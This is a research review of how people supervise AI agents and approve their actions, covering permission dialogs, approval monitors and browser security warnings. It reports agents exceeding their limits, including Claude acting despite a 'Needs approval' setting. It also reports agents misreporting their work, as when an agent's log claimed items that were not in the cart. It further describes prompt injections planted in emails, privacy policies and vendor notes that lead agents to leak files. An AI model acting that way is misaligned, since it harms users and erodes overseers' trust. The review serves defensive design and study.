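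Yet participants noticed less when supervising the agent, reporting no manipulation in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Some didn't recognise the trick but still avoided harm because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

The supervisors' success was partly due to Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. So supervision looked most successful where the agent could avoid the manipulation without help. Supervisors still did better than people working alone on four of the five harder websites, but each rate is based on only about a dozen people.

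The interviews help explain why supervisors missed so much. They tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Eight people said they often missed actions while switching between the two panels, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Trying to understand the agent left them with less attention for the website.

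The recordings limit how far this applies to real supervision. Participants could not take over the browser, and none of their own money or data was at stake. Real users might watch more closely because theirs would be, or less closely because the agent would take much longer and they would have other things to do.

### Instructions in the fine print

Some attacks hide in text that people do not normally read. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, put malicious instructions into long privacy policies that popped up during tasks such as booking a flight. The policies also gave respectable-sounding reasons for collecting data that the task did not need. The researchers tested this on six agents and, for comparison, 39 people.

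The people in this study did the tasks themselves rather than watching an agent. They used a fictional person's details, and the researchers explicitly told them to avoid privacy violations. Of the 39 participants, 38 accepted the malicious policy and 35 entered sensitive information unrelated to the task, a failure rate of 89.74%. Every agent did better, with failure rates ranging from 17.95% for Operator to 74.36% for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

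Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight offers little protection. Their experiment does not test that directly, because no participant was overseeing an agent. Participants may also have been more willing to give out an invented person's insurance number than their own. Another result is unreliable because the paper reports two different figures for it. The share of people who fell for settings that sign the user up to a paid membership by default is 35.90% in the text but 76.92% in the table.

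The study suggests that users would be unlikely to catch such an attack by watching. Someone who skips the privacy policy when filling in a form is unlikely to read it while an agent fills in the form. Participants were also just as willing to hand such tasks to an agent afterwards as before, but they had not seen an agent fail, so they had little reason to change their minds.

Newer agents may resist more of these attacks than the six in the study, but the fine print would be just as hard for people to notice. If the attacker in the inbox example hid the instruction in white text, even a user who read every email carefully would not see it. The first visible sign would be the agent's attempt to send the tax return, and the user would have to judge from that whether something was wrong.

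## What a warning has to say for users to judge the action

A request to approve the agent's next step may be the user's first chance to catch an instruction hidden in an email. The prompt "Allow the assistant to send this email?" gives someone who asked for help with email no reason to refuse. Showing the recipient's address and the attachment's name would help. But an action can look harmless even when the warning shows all its details, because the harm may come from a file the user cannot see or from something the agent did ten minutes earlier.

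### What a command leaves out

Coding agents often ask for approval by showing the exact command they want to run. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete the results of an old build and compile the software again. What the command deletes depends on instructions in a separate file. In one project it deletes only a folder that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The prompt is identical in both cases, so even an expert cannot tell from it what the command will delete.

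Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which the harm was hidden like this, each with a safe twin that used the same request and command. The reviewer was an AI model, not a person. When it saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated environment that they could restore, and gave the model a short report of what had changed. With the report, the model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

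The model reliably approved the safe twins only when it was given a report of what they had done. Showing it the full conversation instead of the command alone reduced harm, but also made it block more of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects from the project's files cut harm to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the safe twins were still blocked. A person reading the same prompt without the report would lack the same information.

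A trial run is less useful for sending an email, since restoring the computer does not unsend it. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the network connection during the trial and reported any attempt to connect.

Some agents don't show the user a command and only ask for approval of a tool by name. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search files to find prices for a customer, and who picks "Always Allow" to avoid more prompts. Later, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home folder. It then emails a sensitive file without another prompt, because the user has already approved both tools. The paper's alternative, ConLeash, offers choices that name the files and the recipient, such as allowing searches only in the sales folder. In a test with 16 people, 15 preferred ConLeash. Participants also chose lasting permissions with such limits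 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the ordinary dialog. These preferences and choices are not evidence that people would refuse harmful actions more often.

Details also help only if users look at them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. When reading a request, 31.8% said they check which file it names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Because people were describing their own habits, the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

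Many practitioners judge a request by whether it fits the task, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve one that did not. They also consider whether they could undo the action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts say whether they can. Checking the file name and the fit with the task will catch a clumsy attack, but both checks fail when the file has an ordinary name and the user expects the agent to send it.

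### A permitted action that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent is checking a company's supplier invoices and the user has told it to give the outside auditor only the totals. An instruction injected into a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, has approved the auditor as a recipient and is expecting a report, so the only thing wrong with the request is what the file contains.

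Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the action itself. Sending a tax return to a stranger is a local violation if the user has forbidden it, because the prompt can show both the file and the address. The violation would be cumulative if the agent first copied the figures into a file called "meeting notes" and then asked to send that file to one of the user's regular contacts.

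A full log of the agent's steps would show the copying, but the user would have to find the relevant entry among many and connect it to the pending request. The HAT-Lab results suggest that people often skip checks that take effort.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for the user. It starts with the user's original instruction, word for word. The file's history appears below that, next to the exact tool, file and recipient of the pending action. A statement of the combined effect appears directly above the decision buttons. In the invoice example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send this file to the auditor. The user can open the log entries that the statement is based on. The screen does not declare the action a violation, so the user still has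 to compare the statement with the instruction.

The statement comes from a monitor that is separate from the agent. The monitor records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and it tracks where every file came from. If the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z, the new file inherits all of their sources:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources from which z may derive. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have copied nothing from some of the files it read. Before an important action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

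However, knowing a file's sources is not enough to judge the invoice case. Correct summary totals also come from the raw rows, so "built from raw invoice rows" could describe either the permitted file or the forbidden one. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent made the file, and the user may also have to open the log entries to see whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

### The user study

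Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and decided whether to approve 12 requests, six of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions. The requests came from email and calendar, cloud document, or purchasing tasks, some of which were 12 steps long.

| Interface | Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
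|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | The description and the precise details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The details, the user's instruction and all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

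People who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, while those who used the ledger approved less than a quarter. Ledger users took about twice as long and refused a few more legitimate requests (14.2% of them), but they were also better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Under a standard model of such decisions, people with only the conventional prompt users' ability to tell them apart would have had to refuse about 29% of the legitimate requests to stop as many unsafe ones.

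Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the ledger organised the same facts around the consequence. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the second reduction is 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The evidence that the ledger is faster is slightly stronger. It saved about five seconds per decision, and the interval for that saving just excludes zero.

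The log added both the user's instruction and the agent's history, so the study cannot separate their effects. Seeing the instruction probably helped the volunteers more than it would help real users, who wrote the instruction themselves and may remember it. Conventional prompts might therefore work somewhat better in practice than they did in the study.

When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. This result is also uncertain, because there were only 30 decisions per interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

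The analysis was exploratory, as the researchers had not registered their comparisons in advance. Half of the requests were malicious, which is unrealistic. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, then at the study's rates, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would raise the chance of stopping the attack from 45% to 76%. Over the 1,000 requests, the user would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five extra hours deciding. The rates would change in practice, since people who hardly ever see an attack probably approve more readily. A screen that takes half a minute to read is too slow for every action, and makes more sense for the few where a mistake would be serious.

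### The system test

The user study assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. A deployed monitor would have to work them out itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 points at which an agent was about to violate the user's instruction and 120 matching harmless points. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms at five of the harmless points (about 4%), which is a high rate when attacks are rare.

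The monitor detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Without the links between files and their sources, it detected only 60.0% of the cumulative violations. Without the user's instruction, it detected 37.5%, and false alarms rose to 12.5%. A general warning about sensitive data would therefore be a poor replacement for the user's own rule. The attacks were scripted, and a set designed to evade the monitor reduced its detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%.

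The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran 120 malicious tasks on an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The agent carried out an unsafe action in 43.3% of these tasks when nothing stopped it, and in 5.0% when the monitor blocked every violation and every unknown case. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, another small model, blocking reduced the rate from 48.3% to 5.8%. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking reduced completion further, to 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

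When the monitor is confident, blocking looks better than asking the user. If the monitor detects 89.2% of violations and users refuse 75.8% of those it explains, warnings stop about 68% of violations, while automatic blocking stops about 89%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases and users would refuse some of the attacks the monitor missed. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor decide the cases it can and asking the user about those it can't, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

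### Faster checking and false confidence

A clear summary can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent built by researchers at Microsoft. Magentic-UI shows its user a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

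In the first study, participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared different ways to summarise a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is loose. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made the process easy to follow but didn't make mistakes in individual steps easy to see.

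For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the trace, with a green tick next to each completed requirement and links to the evidence. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. But those who missed an error were more confident with the new design, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

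Both effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants also had about five minutes to check each finished answer, and did not have to decide whether to let a possible attack go ahead.

In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, possibly because the ledger's statements were correct, while some of the green ticks were not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

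### Where the text comes from

Developers should build a dialog's text from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it, because that account can be wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order, but the cart contained only two. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of 115 practitioners doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and one interviewee had approved an action only for the agent to do something different.

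The ledger takes the tool, file and recipient from the recorded tool call, and its design requires a new check if any of them changes after the user's review. Wu and colleagues likewise based the reports they gave their AI reviewer on what each command did in the trial run. Both methods can still miss something, because a command may behave differently the next time it runs, and the ledger needs complete records, which many real tools may not provide.

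The labels on permission settings have to be accurate too. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They chose the setting "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, but Claude sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and they found in the browser's technical log that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who trusts the label will assume that the agent has done nothing that needs approval if no prompt has appeared.

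## Why users obey some browser warnings and ignore others

A prompt may describe an action accurately and still not stop anyone from approving it. The best evidence on what makes people stop comes from web browsers, which have shown security warnings to millions of people. How often users obey these warnings varies widely. In 2013, users of one browser obeyed more than 90% of its warnings about malicious software, while users of another obeyed fewer than a third of its warnings about insecure connections.

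### Phishing warnings that interrupt

Phishing is the use of fake messages or websites to get passwords and other personal information. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) tested browser phishing warnings on 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that imitated the shop and threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The link led to a fake login page, where most participants saw a warning.

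| Warning | Participants | Entered personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, interrupting | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| None | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The passive warning was a small box with no option except to close it. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the warning did not protect most people.

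Both interrupting warnings forced people to choose, but only Firefox's stopped everyone. Egelman and colleagues attribute much of the difference to appearance. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked like its warning for faulty website certificates, which people had often seen on sites they trusted. Half of the Internet Explorer participants said they recognised the phishing warning, compared with a fifth of the Firefox participants, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. Participants used the browser they already preferred, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

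Some people obeyed the warnings without understanding the danger. Two Internet Explorer users closed the page as soon as the warning appeared, returned to the email, and repeated this four or five times because they thought the website was broken. Nearly a third of the people who obeyed a warning believed that their order would be cancelled, which means they still thought the email was real. The warning protected them anyway because the easiest response, leaving the page, was also safe.

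### Certificate warnings in the laboratory and in use

Before a browser sends private data over an encrypted connection, it checks the website's certificate, a digital proof of identity. An attacker who intercepts the connection will normally fail this check, but so will an honest website with an expired certificate. The browser usually can't tell these cases apart, so it warns the user and lets them decide.

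Early laboratory results were discouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises an experiment by Sunshine and colleagues (2009) in which 100 people saw certificate warnings while looking up information. On their bank's website, 90% of Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 users clicked through, compared with 55% of Firefox 3 users, who saw a redesigned warning. On a university library's website, where less was at stake, the rates were only slightly higher, at 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3.

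A replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found click-through rates of 80% for Firefox 3.5 and 72% for Internet Explorer 7. But 46% of its participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task, so both the replication and the original experiment probably made people look more careless than they were.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by measuring what people did during ordinary browsing. They used statistics from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share them, and recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013.

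| Warning | Chrome: warnings recorded | Chrome: click-through rate | Firefox: warnings recorded | Firefox: click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 6,040,082 | 23.2% | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| Phishing | 386,350 | 18.0% | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| Certificate error | 16,704,666 | 70.2% | 10,976 | 33.0% |

The counts include test versions of the browsers, while the rates are for the standard versions. The exception is Firefox's rate for certificate warnings, which comes from users of a test version and is based on far fewer warnings.

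In five of the six cases, most people obeyed. This is strong evidence against the idea that users ignore every security warning, but the rates for certificate errors are harder to interpret. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that was almost always right, so clicking through nearly always meant taking a real risk. Many certificate warnings were false alarms, and the statistics did not show which ones. The overall click-through rate c is a mixture:

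c = a × c_attack + (1 − a) × c_harmless

Here a is the share of warnings caused by real attacks, and the other two terms are the click-through rates for attacks and for harmless errors. If a was 1%, Chrome's 70.2% could mean that users stopped at every attack and clicked through 70.9% of the harmless errors, or that they clicked through every attack and 69.9% of the harmless errors. So we can tell from the 70.2% that Chrome's users usually disregarded the warning, but hardly anything about how well it protected them against attacks.

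### Why the rates differ

False alarms give people an obvious reason to take certificate warnings less seriously. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted websites set off a false warning. Even an accurate warning can seem wrong. Users clicked through Chrome's malware warning between 11.2% and 24.9% of the time, depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt think the rate varied because Chrome also showed the warning when a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious source. People who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked the advertisement without asking the user.

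Chrome's users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and false alarms alone do not explain the gap. Part of it arose because Firefox stored a user's exception for a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who turned back at the warning for one site and visited another faulty site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users override certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal. If users would have obeyed all of those warnings given the choice, leaving them out of Chrome's click-through rate could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

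Design explains some of the rest. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. When Google showed a version of it to Chrome users, they obeyed 44% of the warnings, according to *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that differences in design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers.

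The number of clicks mattered less than Akhawe and Felt expected. Getting past a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users did so more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to get past, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. Felt and colleagues put the benefit of extra steps at 2–15%, depending on how complicated each step is.

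Differences between users are harder to explain. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, so they had no good technical reason to be less careful. However, they were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warning. The data also covered only users' operating systems and browser versions, not their technical skill.

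Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, and 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. These results fit the idea that repetition wears down attention, which laboratory experiments have tested more directly. Users may also heed expiry warnings more often because they are surprised when a warning interrupts access to a site that used to work.

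People must have been responding to something in the warning. Chrome named the error in its main text, but Firefox named it only in a second dialog, where the type of error made little difference. Hardly anyone looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" in 1.6% of cases, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Any fact that matters to the decision therefore has to appear in the warning itself.

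### Obeying without understanding

Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people understand the danger or, if that failed, to at least get them to leave the site. The old warning discussed certificates and their issuers at an eleventh-grade reading level. The new one said "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might steal passwords, messages or credit card details.

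The researchers tested understanding with 7,537 responses to short online surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malicious software onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. With the old text, 37.7% correctly chose the hacker. The new text raised this to 49.2%, no better than random guessing. Another question asked which data would be at risk on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

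The effect on behaviour was much larger. Chrome showed users of its test releases four versions of the warning, each more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Design | Warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Chrome's old warning gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. The new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and showed the link to continue only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design. It raised obedience by about 26 percentage points, whereas the new wording alone had raised it by about one. Some people may have obeyed only because they did not find the link. The researchers couldn't measure this directly, but they saw no complaints about it in Chrome's help forum.

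The improvement lasted after Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Obedience rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% across 26.5 million warnings in December and early January. The novelty had probably worn off by then, although most users saw at most one certificate warning a month. These rates are more than eleven years old, and browsers have changed their warnings since. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a Firefox redesign that aimed to improve both understanding and obedience, and the company says the redesign met its goals.

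In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. Users gave varied reasons for obeying or continuing, and these depended on the situation. Unlike older research, the study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and the researchers expect further progress to come from correcting many smaller misunderstandings. By then, Felt and colleagues had made Chrome's warnings easier to tell apart by reserving red backgrounds for malware and phishing. This may have reduced the confusion seen among Egelman's participants, although neither study tested this.

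### How far the comparison with agents holds

A browser warning interrupts something the user chose to do, so the user often already has some context. One of Egelman's participants reread the email after seeing the warning, noticed that it contained nothing personal, and decided to log in from the shop's main page instead. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which proposes a more trustworthy approval dialog for browser agents, points out that the dialog is the user's only view of an agent's action. If an assistant is about to forward a tax return, the user may never have opened the email behind the request, so the warning has to supply that context.

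Browser warnings also offer a clear safe choice. The user hasn't reached the site yet, so going back generally undoes nothing, and malware warnings are accurate enough for the browser to recommend it strongly. A permission prompt can't recommend refusal in the same way, because most of the actions that trigger it are legitimate.

Opinionated design could lead users to refuse many legitimate requests in such a prompt. Suppose it raised the refusal rate for all requests by 27.4 points, as the complete redesign did in Chrome's experiment, and one request in 1,000 was an attack. The chance of stopping the attack would rise by 27 points, but the user would also refuse about 274 more legitimate requests. The ledger's 31-point gain came with only about 58 more mistaken refusals. Getting people to refuse more often without helping them judge requests makes sense only if mistaken refusals do little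 harm or most of the warnings are right.

How much a user loses by refusing also differs. Many of Egelman's participants left the fake site even though they thought they would lose their order, which shows that people will accept some loss to be safe. But the orders were worth only a few dollars, and the researchers were paying. A user who refuses a command halfway through a long programming task may have to finish the work alone or start again. In other cases, the user loses little by refusing. If the tax return really was for the new accountant, the user can still send it by hand.

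Browser warnings and agent prompts probably differ most in frequency. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, while users of Claude Code's old default made dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users are unlikely to obey a prompt that appears this often as reliably as they obey Firefox's malware warning. A classifier would produce fewer alerts, but most would be false alarms when attacks are rare, which makes them more like certificate warnings than malware warnings.

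OpenAI's link check is the agent warning most like a browser's. Many of its alarms are likely to be false, as with certificate warnings, but users may lose little by refusing if the agent can find the information on another site. A prominent button for not opening the link would probably help here, but a similar button would be less suitable when the agent asks to send a report that the user requested.

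The HAT-Lab results suggest that the advantage of interrupting people should carry over to agents. However, people sensed something wrong in only 25% of the HAT-Lab tasks with an alert, while Firefox's phishing warning protected all 20 people who saw it. The two studies measured different things, since people can leave a website without noticing what is wrong with it. Firefox warned people that the site was suspected of fraud and gave them a way to leave, whereas people in HAT-Lab had to work out for themselves whether the agent's answer was wrong.

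Agents should also make serious alerts look different from routine prompts, or users may dismiss both the same way, as they did in Internet Explorer. Timing may matter too. Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn (2025) interviewed 18 people for *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* and found that a warning's timing could make them suspect the app that displayed it instead of the link. An alert that interrupts an agent's work when the user has seen nothing unusual might cause similar confusion, though the study is too small to show how often.

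The browser research is also a reason to be cautious about laboratory studies of agents. In a 2007 experiment summarised by Akhawe and Felt, 36% of participants using their own bank passwords clicked through a certificate warning, compared with 53% of all participants, most of whom were playing a role. The volunteers who tested the ledger were also judging invented requests, so users with their own data at stake might refuse more often, unless the rarity of real attacks made them less careful. Records of what users approve in real agents would avoid the artificial setting, but they would share the limitation of Chrome's certificate data unless someone also identified which requests were attacks.

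## How repeated prompts wear down users' attention

To test whether people would stop a dangerous action, Anthropic in 2026 planted one dangerous command among the permission prompts that 1,053 testers answered while they worked. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and those who had already answered many prompts were the least likely to do so. Older research on computer warnings helps explain this decline and suggests ways to slow it.

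### Habituation and the decision not to read

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as an automatic process. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When a similar warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself. Attention recovers if the warning looks different or the person has a break from it.

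Users may also sensibly decide not to read prompts. Suppose that reading a prompt takes ten seconds, that one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, and that careful reading raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points. A user would then spend about 556 hours reading for every dangerous action stopped. Unless the damage would be worse than losing that much time, approving everything makes sense. These numbers are invented, but anyone who sees hundreds of harmless prompts a week could reach a similar conclusion.

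These two kinds of inattention need different remedies. Someone who ignores prompts because they judged the risk to be low will start reading them if they learn that it is higher. A habituated user may want to be careful and still miss the one prompt that matters, because they recognise the dialog before reading it.

Vance and colleagues looked for habituation in the brain by showing 15 people 40 security warnings in an MRI scanner on five consecutive days. Each warning appeared four times a day among pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where gaze came to rest. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and activity in the brain's visual areas also declined as the warnings repeated.

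Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention. Within a day, each repetition reduced participants' eye fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Attention also partly recovered overnight, by an average of 0.37 fixations, or roughly half of what participants had lost during the day.

Both results suggest that much of the decline was automatic. A jiggle adds no information about the danger, so it should make little difference to someone who has decided that warnings aren't worth reading. A night's sleep should not change that decision either. However, participants saw 260 images a day and had no computer of their own at risk, and the experiment measured only where they looked, so it did not test whether they would have obeyed the warnings.

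A second experiment by Vance and colleagues measured how often people obeyed permission warnings over three weeks as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. Participants saw about five warnings a day and obeyed them much less often by the end, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, reports that such changes made people heed warnings 20% more of the time. Users of Claude Code's old default saw far more than five prompts a day, so they had more opportunity to get used to them than the participants did.

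### Making people look again

A dialog can also force people to pay attention to the line that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this on 872 online workers, who were asked to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. One line in the dialog counted how many they had dismissed, and they had no reason to read it. After two and a half minutes, or 22 dialogs in some groups, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

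| Design of the dialog | Noticed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Line highlighted in yellow and black | 15% |
| "Yes" button disabled while a highlight moves to the line, and for a short time afterwards | 59% |
| User must run the mouse over the line | 58% |
| User must retype the line | 73% |

About 60% of the people who saw the ordinary dialog never followed the instruction, even though it kept appearing until their time ran out. Highlighting the line made almost no difference.

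The same highlighting had worked well on people who were new to it. In an earlier experiment in the paper, participants who thought they were reviewing online games saw a dialog asking them to install software. The publisher was either Microsoft or the obviously suspicious "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61% installed the suspicious software and 63% installed the genuine software, so the name hardly mattered. With the publisher's name highlighted, the rates were 39% and 65%. A bright colour may work in a short test of a new warning and stop working once users get used to it, while a forced pause or action keeps more of its effect.

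The five-minute test exaggerates the problem in some ways. The researchers told participants to respond quickly, and ignoring the line was reasonable because it was useless until it changed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues themselves call the experiment artificial in their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). The follow-up also varied how often the dialog appeared. According to Vance and colleagues, when it appeared more often, the share of people who immediately noticed a change fell to about a third.

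Forcing people to look also takes time. Running the mouse over the line added three to four seconds even after practice, which would come to five to seven minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. Retyping takes longer. Such a design could be worthwhile before an agent makes a payment or deletes a folder, but few people would put up with it for every command. It also helps only if the prompt contains the information that matters. A programmer could retype `make clean && make` correctly and still not know what the command will delete.

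### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

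The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
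| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They would have caught about 16 of the missed commands if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently also hard for people. Having these testers review every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

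Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were generally quicker and less careful, that would explain some of the drop. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

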